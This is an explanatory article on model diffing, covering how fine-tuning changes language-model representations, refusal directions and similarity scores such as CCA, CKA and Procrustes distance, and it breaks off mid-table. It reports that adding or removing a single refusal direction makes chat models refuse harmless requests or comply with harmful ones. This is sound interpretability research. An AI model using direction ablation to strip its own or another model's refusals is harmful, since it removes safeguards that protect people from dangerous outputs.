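# Measuring how training and fine-tuning change a neural network's representations

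## What is compared, and what would count as a change

Model diffing is the study of what differs inside two related neural networks, usually two versions of one language model saved before and after some further training. The aim is to learn what the training did to the model's representations, the patterns of numbers into which it turns its input on the way to an answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the task as a search for features or circuits that only one of the models has, or for differences in how the two models use the ones they share. (A feature is whatever inside the network corresponds to a concept; a circuit is a group of components that jointly carry out some computation.)

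A language model trained only on internet text will often comply with a request for bomb-making instructions, while the chat assistant fine-tuned from it will usually refuse. We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the assistant has a concept that the original model lacked, or has the same concepts connected to different outputs.

An analysis of one model may find the parts that drive its answers, but it cannot show whether the latest training put them there or the previous version already had them. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem explanatory underdetermination. It describes a model's history as a sequence of checkpoints (saved copies) $M_0, M_1, \dots, M_T$, where each $M_t = I_t(M_{t-1})$ is the result of an intervention $I_t$ on the previous one. Any claim about what $I_t$ did requires examining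 both $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$.

### Where the versions come from

Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of text, teaching it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This produces the base model. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model on example answers. Developers usually follow this with training on preferences or rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first fits a separate reward model to people's judgements. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The result is a chat model, which many developers label "Instruct".

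Released models don't always come from successive stages of the same training process. One much-studied trio consists of Llama-3.1-8B, Meta's base model with 8 billion parameters; Meta's own Instruct version; and Tülu 3 SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base on its own data. The SFT and Instruct models were trained separately from that base, so a difference between them is not the effect of Meta's later training stages.

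### The activation matrix

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, $h'_\ell$ is the stream after attention's output has been added, and $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is a small network that works on each token's vector separately. The stream is convenient to examine because layers only add to it, so at any depth it equals the token's initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

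To compare two models, a researcher picks a layer, runs $n$ inputs through the first model, and stacks the activations as the rows of a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. For Llama-3.1-8B, $d$ is 4,096. Running the same inputs through the second model gives a matrix $Y$. Row $i$ of $X$ and row $i$ of $Y$ come from the same input, which might be one token in a long text or the last token of a prompt. The choice of inputs matters because, if none of the $n$ prompts is dangerous, neither matrix will show how the models process dangerous prompts.

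### Concepts as directions

The columns of $X$ correspond to single coordinates, and it would be handy if each coordinate stood for one concept. Mostly they don't. Individual neurons often respond to several things that look unrelated, so researchers work instead with the assumption that a concept is a direction, a unit vector $\phi$ that may point anywhere in the $d$-dimensional space. An activation is then roughly a weighted sum of such directions,

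$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i,$$

and the projection $\phi_i^\top h(x)$ measures approximately how strongly concept $i$ is present on input $x$.

Refusal supplied one of the best-known examples. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged a chat model's activations over harmful prompts, averaged them again over harmless ones, and subtracted:

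$$r = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}} h_\ell(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}} h_\ell(x).$$

In each of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they found a direction of this kind that controls refusal. Adding $r$ to the residual stream makes the model refuse harmless requests. Removing it, by replacing every $h$ with $h - \hat r \hat r^\top h$ (where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one), makes the model comply with harmful requests. The recipe contrasts kinds of prompt rather than refusals and answers, and the difference matters in a model that seldom refuses.

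A model has more than 4,096 concepts, so if concepts are directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, they can't all be at right angles. Under the superposition hypothesis, networks fit in far more directions than dimensions by making them nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference and makes some neurons take part in many concepts. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis because neurons with several meanings can also arise in networks with enough dimensions to give each concept its own. They also list concepts that no single direction captures well. Refusal may also be more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses measurements of refusal directions to argue that refusals of benign requests lie along a different and less stable direction than refusals of harmful ones.

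### Finding directions without knowing what to look for

The difference of means works when somebody already has a concept in mind and prompts to go with it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for directions without either. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary. An encoder computes a code, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

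$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The code $z$ is several times longer than $h$, and $\sigma$ sets many of its entries to zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

over a large collection of activations. The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss and punishes a poor copy. The other punishes the total size of the code and pushes most entries to zero, with $\lambda$ setting the exchange rate. Without that pressure the dictionary could rebuild each activation in endlessly many ways, most of them meaningless. (Designers also fix the length of each decoder column, or the network would cheat by shrinking $z$ and stretching the columns.) Each entry of $z$, together with its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is a latent: the entry gives an activation strength and the column a direction.

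A latent is only a candidate for a single concept, although its strongest inputs often suggest one, such as weapons. In absorption, a latent for words starting with S may fail to activate on "short" because a more specific latent for "short" has taken over part of its direction. In a larger dictionary, one latent may split into several. The most serious problem for comparing models is that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their latents, according to Barez and colleagues. A researcher who trains one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model, and finds that half the latents have no partner, therefore cannot yet attribute the difference to chat tuning. To avoid this problem, work on model pairs tends either to reuse a single dictionary for both models or to train a joint one, called a crosscoder.

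### Whose coordinates?

Directions raise a similar problem because the residual stream has no preferred axes. We can rotate everything a network's layers write to the stream and have every layer undo the rotation when it reads. The outputs stay the same (again ignoring the rescaling steps), but every activation $h$ becomes $Qh$, where $Q$ is the rotation. Two networks trained independently from different random weights may differ by such a rotation, and comparing their refusal directions number by number would then be meaningless. The networks could treat refusal identically while their refusal directions had a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 0.016 in magnitude, which is typical of two random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

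Independent networks therefore need an alignment step. In *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) distinguish measuring how similar two systems' representations are from bringing them into a shared space, which allows more detailed comparisons. SVCCA, CKA and Procrustes distance measure similarity, either by searching for the best match between $X$ and $Y$ or by using quantities that rotation doesn't change.

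A fine-tuned model starts as an exact copy of its parent, so $X = Y$ before the first training step. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights, but it's reasonable to expect a given coordinate to mean much the same in both models afterwards, and so to compare directions by their cosine without aligning the models first. This isn't guaranteed, because directions can drift. Over a long training run, a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) or an SAE from one checkpoint works less well on another.

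There is some direct evidence that parent and descendant still share coordinates in the Llama trio, at least at the layer tested. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) computed a truthfulness direction for each model, as the difference between mean activations on true and false statements, and found the three directions very similar. A probe built on the base model also separated true from false in the Instruct model's activations about as well as the Instruct model's own probe, to within four percentage points on all six test sets. A wholesale rotation of the representation space would have made the base model's probe fail on the Instruct model.

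### Four ways for a concept to change

Suppose, then, that somebody reports that chat tuning changed the concept of refusal. The claim could mean any of four things.

The base model and the chat model may both have a direction for refusal, but the two directions may point different ways. Cosine similarity measures how closely they align. Du and colleagues found very low similarity between the base model's refusal direction and those of both tuned Llamas, even though the truthfulness directions in the same models agree. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, tuned three base models from different families themselves and also found that the refusal directions moved away from those of the base models.

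Even within one model, the cosine between two estimates of a refusal direction depends on the prompts used, so no fixed cutoff can show that training changed the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that directions estimated from small random samples had a mean cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full pool of prompts, but only 0.70 with a direction built from a separate set of test prompts. A cosine of 0.7 between a base model and its chat version would therefore be weak evidence of change if the two estimates came from different prompts. The choice of layer and token position also matters. Du and colleagues searched all of them for the most effective refusal vector, and if that search selects different layers or positions in two models, some of the difference between the vectors comes from that selection rather than from training.

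Alternatively, tuning may have added or deleted the concept. Refusal is mostly present before chat tuning, even though safety training teaches it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, found that base models refuse 48% of harmful requests and chat models refuse 90%, while both refuse 3% of harmless ones. They could also switch refusal on and off in the base model with a vector taken from a chat model's activations, and Arditi and colleagues saw the chat model's direction already active in base models on harmful prompts. The exception was LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. Later base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot transcripts on the web, in which case they already reflect chatbot behavior before their own chat tuning. Barez and colleagues also warn that current dictionary methods can't tell a new feature from an old one that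 has rotated, so moved and added concepts are easy to confuse in practice.

A direction can also stay the same but activate on different inputs. In symbols, $\phi$ is fixed while $\alpha(x) = \phi^\top h(x)$ changes for some $x$. For example, a refusal direction might activate on a question about killing a frozen computer program in the tuned model but not in the base model. Nguyen and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound dangerous rose from 6.0% to 59.6% after SFT. The increase suggests that the direction's activation on those prompts changed, but refusal counts can't prove it. The activation might be unchanged while the rest of the network has become more likely to produce a refusal in response to it.

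That is the remaining possibility: later layers respond differently to the same signal. To test it, a researcher adds one fixed vector to both models and watches what comes out. Du and colleagues did this with the base Llama's refusal direction, and also removed it. Their results, as the share of answers that open with a stock refusal phrase, over 100 prompts of each kind:

| Model | Harmless prompts, untouched | Base direction added | Own direction added | Harmful prompts, untouched | Base direction removed | Own direction removed |
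|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1% | 59% | 59% | 21% | 17% | 17% |
| SFT | 1% | 85% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Instruct | 0% | 8% | 100% | 98% | 95% | 1% |

The same vector produces refusals 59% of the time in the base model, 85% in the SFT model and 8% in Instruct. Du and colleagues summarise this as limited transfer from base to tuned models, which is right for Instruct but understates the SFT result, where the vector produces refusals more often than in the base model. Removing it has almost no effect in either tuned model, so neither depends on it. The SFT model still refuses 79% of harmful prompts after its own refusal direction is removed, which suggests its refusals don't all depend on the single vector the recipe finds.

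Training has rewritten a model's representations if the direction for a concept has moved, or if a concept has been added or lost. If only the inputs that activate the direction have changed, or how later layers respond to it, then the model still has the concepts it learned in pretraining but uses them differently. It is an open question how much of the effect of alignment training comes from each kind of change.

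The evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning reuses or rewrites the mechanism behind refusal. The chat model's direction works in the base model, which suggests that fine-tuning made more use of an existing mechanism, but the base model's direction barely works in Instruct, which suggests rewriting. Both results may arise because the method for finding the direction picks out different things in the two models. The base Llama refuses only a fifth of harmful prompts, so the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless prompts probably reflects dangerous subject matter more than refusal. In that case, the low cosine compares two related concepts, and refusal itself may have changed much less than the cosine suggests.

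## How the similarity scores are computed

A similarity score reduces the activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ to one number. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines more than thirty such scores. CKA, Procrustes distance, and the scores based on canonical correlations matter most for comparing versions of a model. They differ in which changes to the activations leave the score unaffected, and in how much weight they give to directions along which the activations vary little.

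All the scores start with centering, which subtracts from each column its average over the $n$ inputs. From here on, $X$ and $Y$ are centered. The Frobenius norm $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so $\|X\|_F^2$ measures the total variance of the activations.

A toy case makes the scores easier to compare. Let $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$ be centered vectors with one entry per input, each of length one and all at right angles. Each is a pattern across the inputs. Perhaps $u_1$ tracks whether a prompt is prose or code, $u_2$ whether it is harmful, and $u_3$ whether it ends in a question mark. The base model has two coordinates, and so does the tuned one:

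$$X = [\,a u_1,\; b u_2\,], \qquad Y = [\,a u_1,\; b u_3\,], \qquad a > b.$$

Training left the strong coordinate unchanged and completely replaced the weak one, so the tuned model no longer represents harm. The lost pattern accounted for $b^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of the variance, which is 10% for $a=3$, $b=1$ and just under 1% for $a=10$, $b=1$.

### Canonical correlations

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds patterns across the inputs that both models contain, whichever coordinates hold them. It chooses a weight vector $w$ for the columns of $X$ and another, $v$, for those of $Y$, so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible:

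$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,v} \frac{\langle Xw,\; Yv\rangle}{\|Xw\|\,\|Yv\|}.$$

The next pair of sums maximises the correlation again, but must be uncorrelated with the pair already found, and so on until the narrower matrix runs out of columns. Nobody has to search for the pairs one at a time. As Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, explain, the correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ are the singular values of

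$$(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\, X^\top Y\, (Y^\top Y)^{-1/2}.$$

(A matrix's singular values measure how much it stretches space along its main axes.) The outer factors rescale each model's activations until they vary equally in every direction, which removes information about which directions varied most. In the toy case, the canonical correlations are 1 and 0 whatever $a$ and $b$ are, so their average is 0.5.

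### SVCCA and projection weighting

A plain average has an obvious weakness in a real layer, where many directions carry little but noise. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, found that 25 well-chosen directions of a 512-neuron layer gave an image classifier nearly the same accuracy as the whole layer. An average over all 512 canonical correlations would mostly measure the other 487. Their remedy, singular vector canonical correlation analysis, removes weak directions first:

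1. Use a singular value decomposition to put the directions of $X$, and separately those of $Y$, in order of variance.
2. In each matrix keep the top directions that together explain 99% of the variance, and drop the rest.
3. Run CCA on what remains and average the correlations, dividing by the number of directions in the smaller of the two reduced sets.

With $a=3$, the strong direction explains 90% of the variance, so the cut keeps both directions and SVCCA is 0.5. With $a=10$, it explains $100/101$, or 99.01%, so the cut discards the direction that training replaced and SVCCA is 1.0.

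That result depends on how one reads the 99% rule. The main text of *SVCCA* states the rule in terms of variance, which means squared singular values, but its appendix sums the singular values themselves, so two groups following the paper could publish different scores for the same pair of models. Under the appendix's rule, the strong direction accounts for only $10/11$ of the total, so both directions are kept and the score stays at 0.5. This version drops the replaced direction only once $a$ reaches $99b$.

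Because the last step divides by the number of directions in the smaller layer, the score can also miss directions that only the larger layer has. Raghu and colleagues imagine a layer $A$ with 50 directions, a layer $B$ with the same 50 plus 150 directions of noise, and a layer $C$ with the same 50 plus 150 other useful ones. CCA gives the same correlations for $A$ with $B$ as for $A$ with $C$. If the noise is weak enough, the 99% cut reduces $B$ to 50 directions and leaves $C$ with 200, but the average is still 1.0 for both pairs because the divisor is 50 each time. Likewise, a chat model that kept every direction of its base model and added 150 new ones would get an SVCCA of 1.0. Anyone looking for concepts that training added should therefore report how many directions the cut kept in each model.

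Morcos and colleagues deal with weak directions by weighting them down. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

$$\mathrm{PWCCA} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|,$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum $Xw_i$, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A correlation counts for more if its pattern accounts for more of the original activations. The toy case gives $a/(a+b)$, which is 0.75 for $a=3$ and 0.91 for $a=10$. Since the weights come from $X$ alone, comparing the base model with the chat model may give a different number from comparing the chat model with the base. The weights also depend on the axes in which somebody happens to write $X$, an awkward property for a residual stream that has no preferred axes.

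### The argument over linear maps

Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that stays the same when an invertible matrix $A$ multiplies the activations $X$, because the next layer can undo the multiplication. If that layer computes $\sigma(XW)$, replacing $X$ with $XA$ and $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ leaves its output unchanged. CCA has this invariance because $Xw = (XA)(A^{-1}w)$, so the columns of $X$ and $XA$ have the same set of weighted sums.

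SVCCA is invariant to an invertible linear map $A$ only when $A$ doesn't change which directions the SVD truncation keeps. In the toy case with $a=10$, multiplying the weak column of both matrices by ten lowers SVCCA from 1.0 to 0.5. This supports the survey by Klabunde and colleagues, which doesn't list SVCCA as invariant to all such maps, over *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which does.

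Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argued that the invariance is a mistake. A score that has it cannot distinguish two networks that agree only in their strongest directions from two that agree only in their weakest, yet the strength of a direction seems to matter. Networks that start from different random weights end up with similar strong directions, and distances between activations, which depend mostly on the strong directions, are useful for tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another. $A$ also affects training. Gradient descent learns fastest along directions of high variance, so two networks related by $A$ may give the same outputs now but learn different things from the next batch of data.

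They also proved that every score with this invariance becomes useless when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Suppose a researcher uses CCA to compare the last-token activations of 100 prompts in two models as wide as Llama-3.1-8B. Barring coincidences, linear combinations of the 4,096 columns of $X$ can produce any centered pattern over the 100 prompts, and so can those of $Y$. All 99 canonical correlations therefore equal 1, even for unrelated models. Adding inputs reduces this problem slowly. For two matrices of random noise, the average squared canonical correlation is about $d/n$, which for $d = 4{,}096$ is still 0.41 at 10,000 tokens.

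### Linear CKA

Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), which ignores rotations but not stretches. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

Each entry of $Y^\top X$ measures how one coordinate of the tuned model varies with one coordinate of the base model. CKA squares these entries, adds them up, and divides by a term that keeps the result between 0 and 1.

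The same number comes out of a comparison of inputs instead of coordinates. Let $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. These are Gram matrices, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and $K_{ij}$ is the dot product of the base model's activations on inputs $i$ and $j$. It is large when the model represents the two inputs alike. The bridge between the two views is the identity

$$\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}.$$

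So CKA is high when inputs that lie close together in one model also lie close together in the other. The general definition uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}(L,L)}},$$

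where $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ does the centering. In this form one can swap the dot product for another measure of likeness, called a kernel. Kornblith and colleagues tried a kernel that fades with distance and got similar results in most experiments, so most people use the linear one. For language models the version with $X^\top X$ is usually the practical choice. A million tokens would need a Gram matrix with a trillion entries, while $X^\top X$ for Llama-3.1-8B has fewer than 17 million.

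To compare CKA with CCA, Kornblith and colleagues rewrote it in terms of each model's main patterns. Let $u^X_i$ be the $i$-th strongest pattern in $X$ and $\lambda^X_i$ its variance (more exactly, the squared singular value), and likewise for $Y$. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \lambda^X_i \lambda^Y_j \,\langle u^X_i, u^Y_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (\lambda^X_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (\lambda^Y_j)^2}}.$$

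Removing the $\lambda$s from the numerator and dividing by the number of columns instead gives the average squared canonical correlation. CKA therefore measures the same overlaps as CCA but multiplies each by the variance of both patterns, so a pattern with a tenth of another's variance gets a hundredth of the weight. In the toy case, CKA is $a^4/(a^4+b^4)$, which for $b=1$ is 0.988 when $a=3$ and 0.9999 when $a=10$.

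CKA can still be used when there are fewer inputs than coordinates, but it comes out too high. In $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, $n = 100$ random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their Gram matrix is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. Two unrelated matrices of noise then have a CKA of about $d/(d+n)$, or 0.98. The inflation is smaller for real activations because they vary mostly along fewer directions. Klabunde and colleagues point to a corrected estimate of HSIC for this problem. Without that correction, a CKA of 0.98 computed from 100 prompts is very weak evidence that two representations are similar.

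### Procrustes distance

Orthogonal Procrustes distance comes from laying one cloud of activations over the other. We may rotate or reflect $Y$ however we like, but not stretch it, and the distance is whatever mismatch remains:

$$d(X,Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \|X - YQ\|_F.$$

Finding the best $Q$ takes a single decomposition. Expanding the square gives $\|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q^\top Y^\top X)$, and only the last term depends on $Q$. If $Y^\top X = USV^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, the best choice is $Q = UV^\top$, and the trace becomes the sum of the singular values. That sum is the nuclear norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, so

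$$d^2(X,Y) = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|Y^\top X\|_*.$$

This raw distance grows with the size of the activations. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) divides each matrix by its Frobenius norm before computing the distance. The squared distance then runs from 0, for matrices that match after a rotation, to 2, for matrices with no pattern in common. In the toy case, the squared distance is $2b^2/(a^2+b^2)$, which is 0.2 for $a=3$ and 0.02 for $a=10$.

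Papers also report the unsquared distance, or the angle whose cosine is $1 - d^2/2$. The same change can look negligible or noticeable depending on which measure a paper uses. For $a=10$, the squared distance is 0.02 out of 2, the unsquared distance is 0.14 out of 1.41, and the angle is 8 degrees out of 90. The unsquared distance and the angle both obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the base model to the final chat model can't exceed the distance from base to SFT plus the distance from SFT to the final model. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) recommends measures with this property for this kind of comparison. The squared distance and $1-\mathrm{CKA}$ don't guarantee it.

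Procrustes distance, like CCA, fits a mapping between coordinates, while CKA compares pairs of inputs. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, showed that Procrustes distance can also be computed from the Gram matrices alone, without fitting a rotation, so this difference is fairly superficial. The nuclear-norm formula also works for models of different widths. Procrustes distance uses the sum of the singular values of $Y^\top X$, while CKA uses the sum of their squares. CKA therefore gives less relative weight to weak patterns that both models share, because these produce small singular values. Harvey and colleagues found that the two scores are too loosely related to be used interchangeably.

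Procrustes distance is also related to what a later layer could read from the activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) proves that the distance between suitably normalized representations limits how much the outputs of linear decoders trained on them can differ, on average over many possible decoding targets. The distance can therefore be small even when the outputs differ greatly for one target, which may be the only one a safety researcher cares about.

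For a model and its fine-tuned descendant, one can compute the simpler quantity $\|X-Y\|_F$, with no rotation. This raw difference is meaningful because the two start out with the same axes. The amount by which the best rotation shrinks it shows how much of the change was a rotation.

### Scores from nearest neighbours

Some scores use only each input's nearest neighbours. For each input, each model gives a list of the $k$ inputs with the most similar activations. The $k$-nearest-neighbour Jaccard similarity is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on at least one, averaged over all inputs. CKNNA, which *RL's Razor* (2025) defines alongside CKA, is CKA computed only over pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. These scores respond to local rearrangements that a global score averages away, but they require a choice of $k$.

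### What the scores ignore

The table follows the classifications by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues, except in its last column. It assumes that the researcher centers and scales the matrices before computing Procrustes distance; otherwise, shifts and changes of scale would affect the distance.

| Change to every activation in a layer | CCA | SVCCA | PWCCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes | Neighbours (by cosine) | Real change in a descendant? |
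|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect | ignored | ignored | counted | ignored | ignored | ignored | Yes, unless later layers rotate to match |
| Multiply by one positive number | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | Usually: it alters the weight of what later layers add |
| Add one constant vector | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | ignored | counted | Yes, unless later layers subtract it |
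| Stretch some directions more than others | ignored | ignored if the cut keeps the same directions | counted | counted | counted | counted | Yes, unless later layers undo it |

Ignoring rotations makes sense for two independently trained networks, whose axes are unrelated. A descendant's later layers, however, begin as copies of its parent's and read the activations in the parent's axes. If fine-tuning rotates, shifts or stretches the activations in one layer, this affects the output unless the later weights change to cancel it exactly. Kornblith and colleagues' $A^{-1}W$ is an example of such a correction. In a transformer, every later module that reads the residual stream would need the same correction.

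If fine-tuning did nothing but add Arditi and colleagues' refusal vector to every activation at one layer, the tuned model would refuse nearly everything. But centering would subtract the vector again, so CCA, SVCCA and CKA at that layer would all equal 1, and Procrustes distance would be 0. Comparing the column averages before centering takes one line of code and would reveal the change.

Or suppose fine-tuning shrinks the activations along the refusal direction to a hundredth of their former size. The model would probably stop refusing, much as it does when researchers remove the direction. Every canonical correlation would still be 1, because shrinking is an invertible map. CKA and Procrustes distance would change, in proportion to the variance that was originally along that direction.

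The scores can also miss a concept that moves. Write the base model's activations as $X = Z\Phi$, where column $i$ of $Z$ records how strongly concept $i$ is present on each input and row $i$ of $\Phi$ is that concept's direction. Assume that the directions are perpendicular. Now let training move the refusal direction to a part of the space that no other concept uses, giving $Y = Z\Phi'$. Because the rows of $\Phi$ and of $\Phi'$ are perpendicular unit vectors,

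$$XX^\top = Z\Phi\Phi^\top Z^\top = ZZ^\top = YY^\top.$$

The Gram matrices are identical, so CKA is exactly 1 and Procrustes distance is exactly 0, even though the cosine between the old and new refusal directions is 0. If the directions were only nearly perpendicular, as superposition would make them, the scores would change slightly. A high CKA between a base and a chat model is therefore not evidence against Du and colleagues' finding that the two models have different refusal directions. CKA measures whether the same inputs activate the same concepts to the same degree, and a direction can move without affecting that. A score at one layer also cannot detect a change in how later layers respond to the same signal.

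### How a concept can vanish from the score

Here are the values for the toy case together. Training replaced one of the two coordinates in full.

| Score | In terms of $a$ and $b$ | $a=3,\ b=1$ | $a=10,\ b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | $1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| SVCCA (99% of variance) | depends on the cut | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | $a/(a+b)$ | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | $2b^2/(a^2+b^2)$ | 0.2 | 0.02 |
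| Linear CKA | $a^4/(a^4+b^4)$ | 0.988 | 0.9999 |

Converting the Procrustes distance $d$ into a similarity, $1 - d^2/2$, gives $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$. Every row except SVCCA then has the form $a^p/(a^p+b^p)$, with $p$ equal to 0 for plain CCA, 1 for projection weighting, 2 for Procrustes and 4 for CKA. The higher the power, the less the loss of a weak pattern lowers the score. None of these powers is the correct one. With $p=0$, a direction full of noise counts as much as the most important concept in the layer, which is why people moved away from plain CCA. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* defines a family of distances that runs from CCA to Procrustes, depending on how much one evens out the variances first.

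The pattern carries over to a layer with many directions. If their variances are $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ and training replaces the $k$-th pattern with an unrelated one of the same variance, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = 1 - \frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}, \qquad d^2 = \frac{2\lambda_k}{\sum_i \lambda_i}.$$

A mismatch on a concept with 1% of the variance adds 0.02 to the squared Procrustes distance, however the rest of the variance is distributed. The same mismatch lowers CKA by 0.01 if the layer has a hundred equally strong directions, but by only 0.0001 if one direction holds the other 99%. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive how sensitive each score is to directions of different variance and likewise find that CKA depends most on the strongest. They also conclude that what counts as a good score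 varies with both the measure and the dataset.

A concept that carries little variance, as safety-relevant concepts may well do, can therefore vanish while the score stays near 1. A concept's variance depends partly on the researcher's choice of inputs. If the concept is present on a fraction $q$ of them, and its presence moves the activation by a distance $s$, its variance is $q(1-q)s^2$. In a set of prompts that is half harmful and half harmless, the variance of harmfulness is $0.25s^2$. In ordinary text where one token in a hundred involves anything harmful, it is about $0.01s^2$, roughly 25 times less. CKA squares the variance, so the concept's weight in the numerator falls by a factor of more than 600. The same two models could score close to 1 on web text and clearly lower on the balanced prompts.

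## Tests of the scores where the answer is known

Researchers can't directly check a CKA of 0.95 between a base model and its chat version, because they don't know how similar the two really are. They have therefore tested similarity scores on cases where they know something about the answer: representations they damaged themselves, pairs of representations they generated to have nothing in common, and pairs of networks whose differences in behavior they measured by other means.

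### Deleting directions and changing seeds

Ding and colleagues judged the scores by whether they respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore changes that don't (specificity). They mainly used BERT base, a 2018 language model from Google with 12 layers of 768 neurons each.

A distance of 0.1 means something different in each score, so Ding and colleagues needed a way to decide what counted as large. They used the distance between two BERTs pretrained from different random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. They expected such a pair to be essentially similar, so they called a change detectable only if it moved the score more than changing the seed did.

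One test of sensitivity deleted principal components from BERT's last-layer activations, starting with the directions of least variance. At each stage, a probe was trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. Before any components were deleted, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Score | Share of components gone before the change was detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
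|---|---|---|
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA does not detect the deletion until only about 23 of the 768 directions are left, and by then the probe has lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The paper's introduction puts the limit lower, at the top ten components. One would expect this from a score that weights each direction by the square of its variance.

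The specificity test gave nearly the opposite ranking. For five pairs of BERTs, Ding and colleagues compared every layer of one network with every layer of both. According to projection-weighted CCA, layer 7 of the first BERT was further from layer 7 of the second than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did much better, placing the second BERT's layer 7 closer than layers 4 and 10 of the first. Procrustes distance did this only for layers four or five away from layer 7. Ding and colleagues suspect that a new seed mostly disturbs the weak directions. If so, CKA does well here because it is insensitive to those directions, which is also why it missed the deletions.

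They then replaced these intuitions with numbers. From a set of representations they picked the one with the highest accuracy on some task, and measured how far every other representation was from it, both in accuracy and according to the score. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a larger distance always goes with a larger gap in accuracy. These are the results for language models:

| What varied | Behaviour | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
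|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining seed, layer | Probe for question answering | 0.862 | 0.876 | 0.763 |
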